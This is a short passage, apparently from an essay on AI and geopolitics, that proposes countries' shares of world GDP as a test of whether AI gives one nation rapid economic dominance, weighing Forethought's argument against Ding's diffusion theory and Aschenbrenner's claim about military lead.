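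Countries' shares of world GDP would provide a later but clearer test of Forethought's argument. For the United States to go from 25 to 50 percent of world output in ten years, its economy would have to triple relative to the rest of the world's, growing about 12 percent faster each year. A slow rise in its share over several decades, as AI spread through ordinary businesses, would fit Ding's theory much better. Neither pattern would rule out Aschenbrenner's claim that a few months' lead could bring military dominance, because a country could gain that dominance before its share of world output changed.
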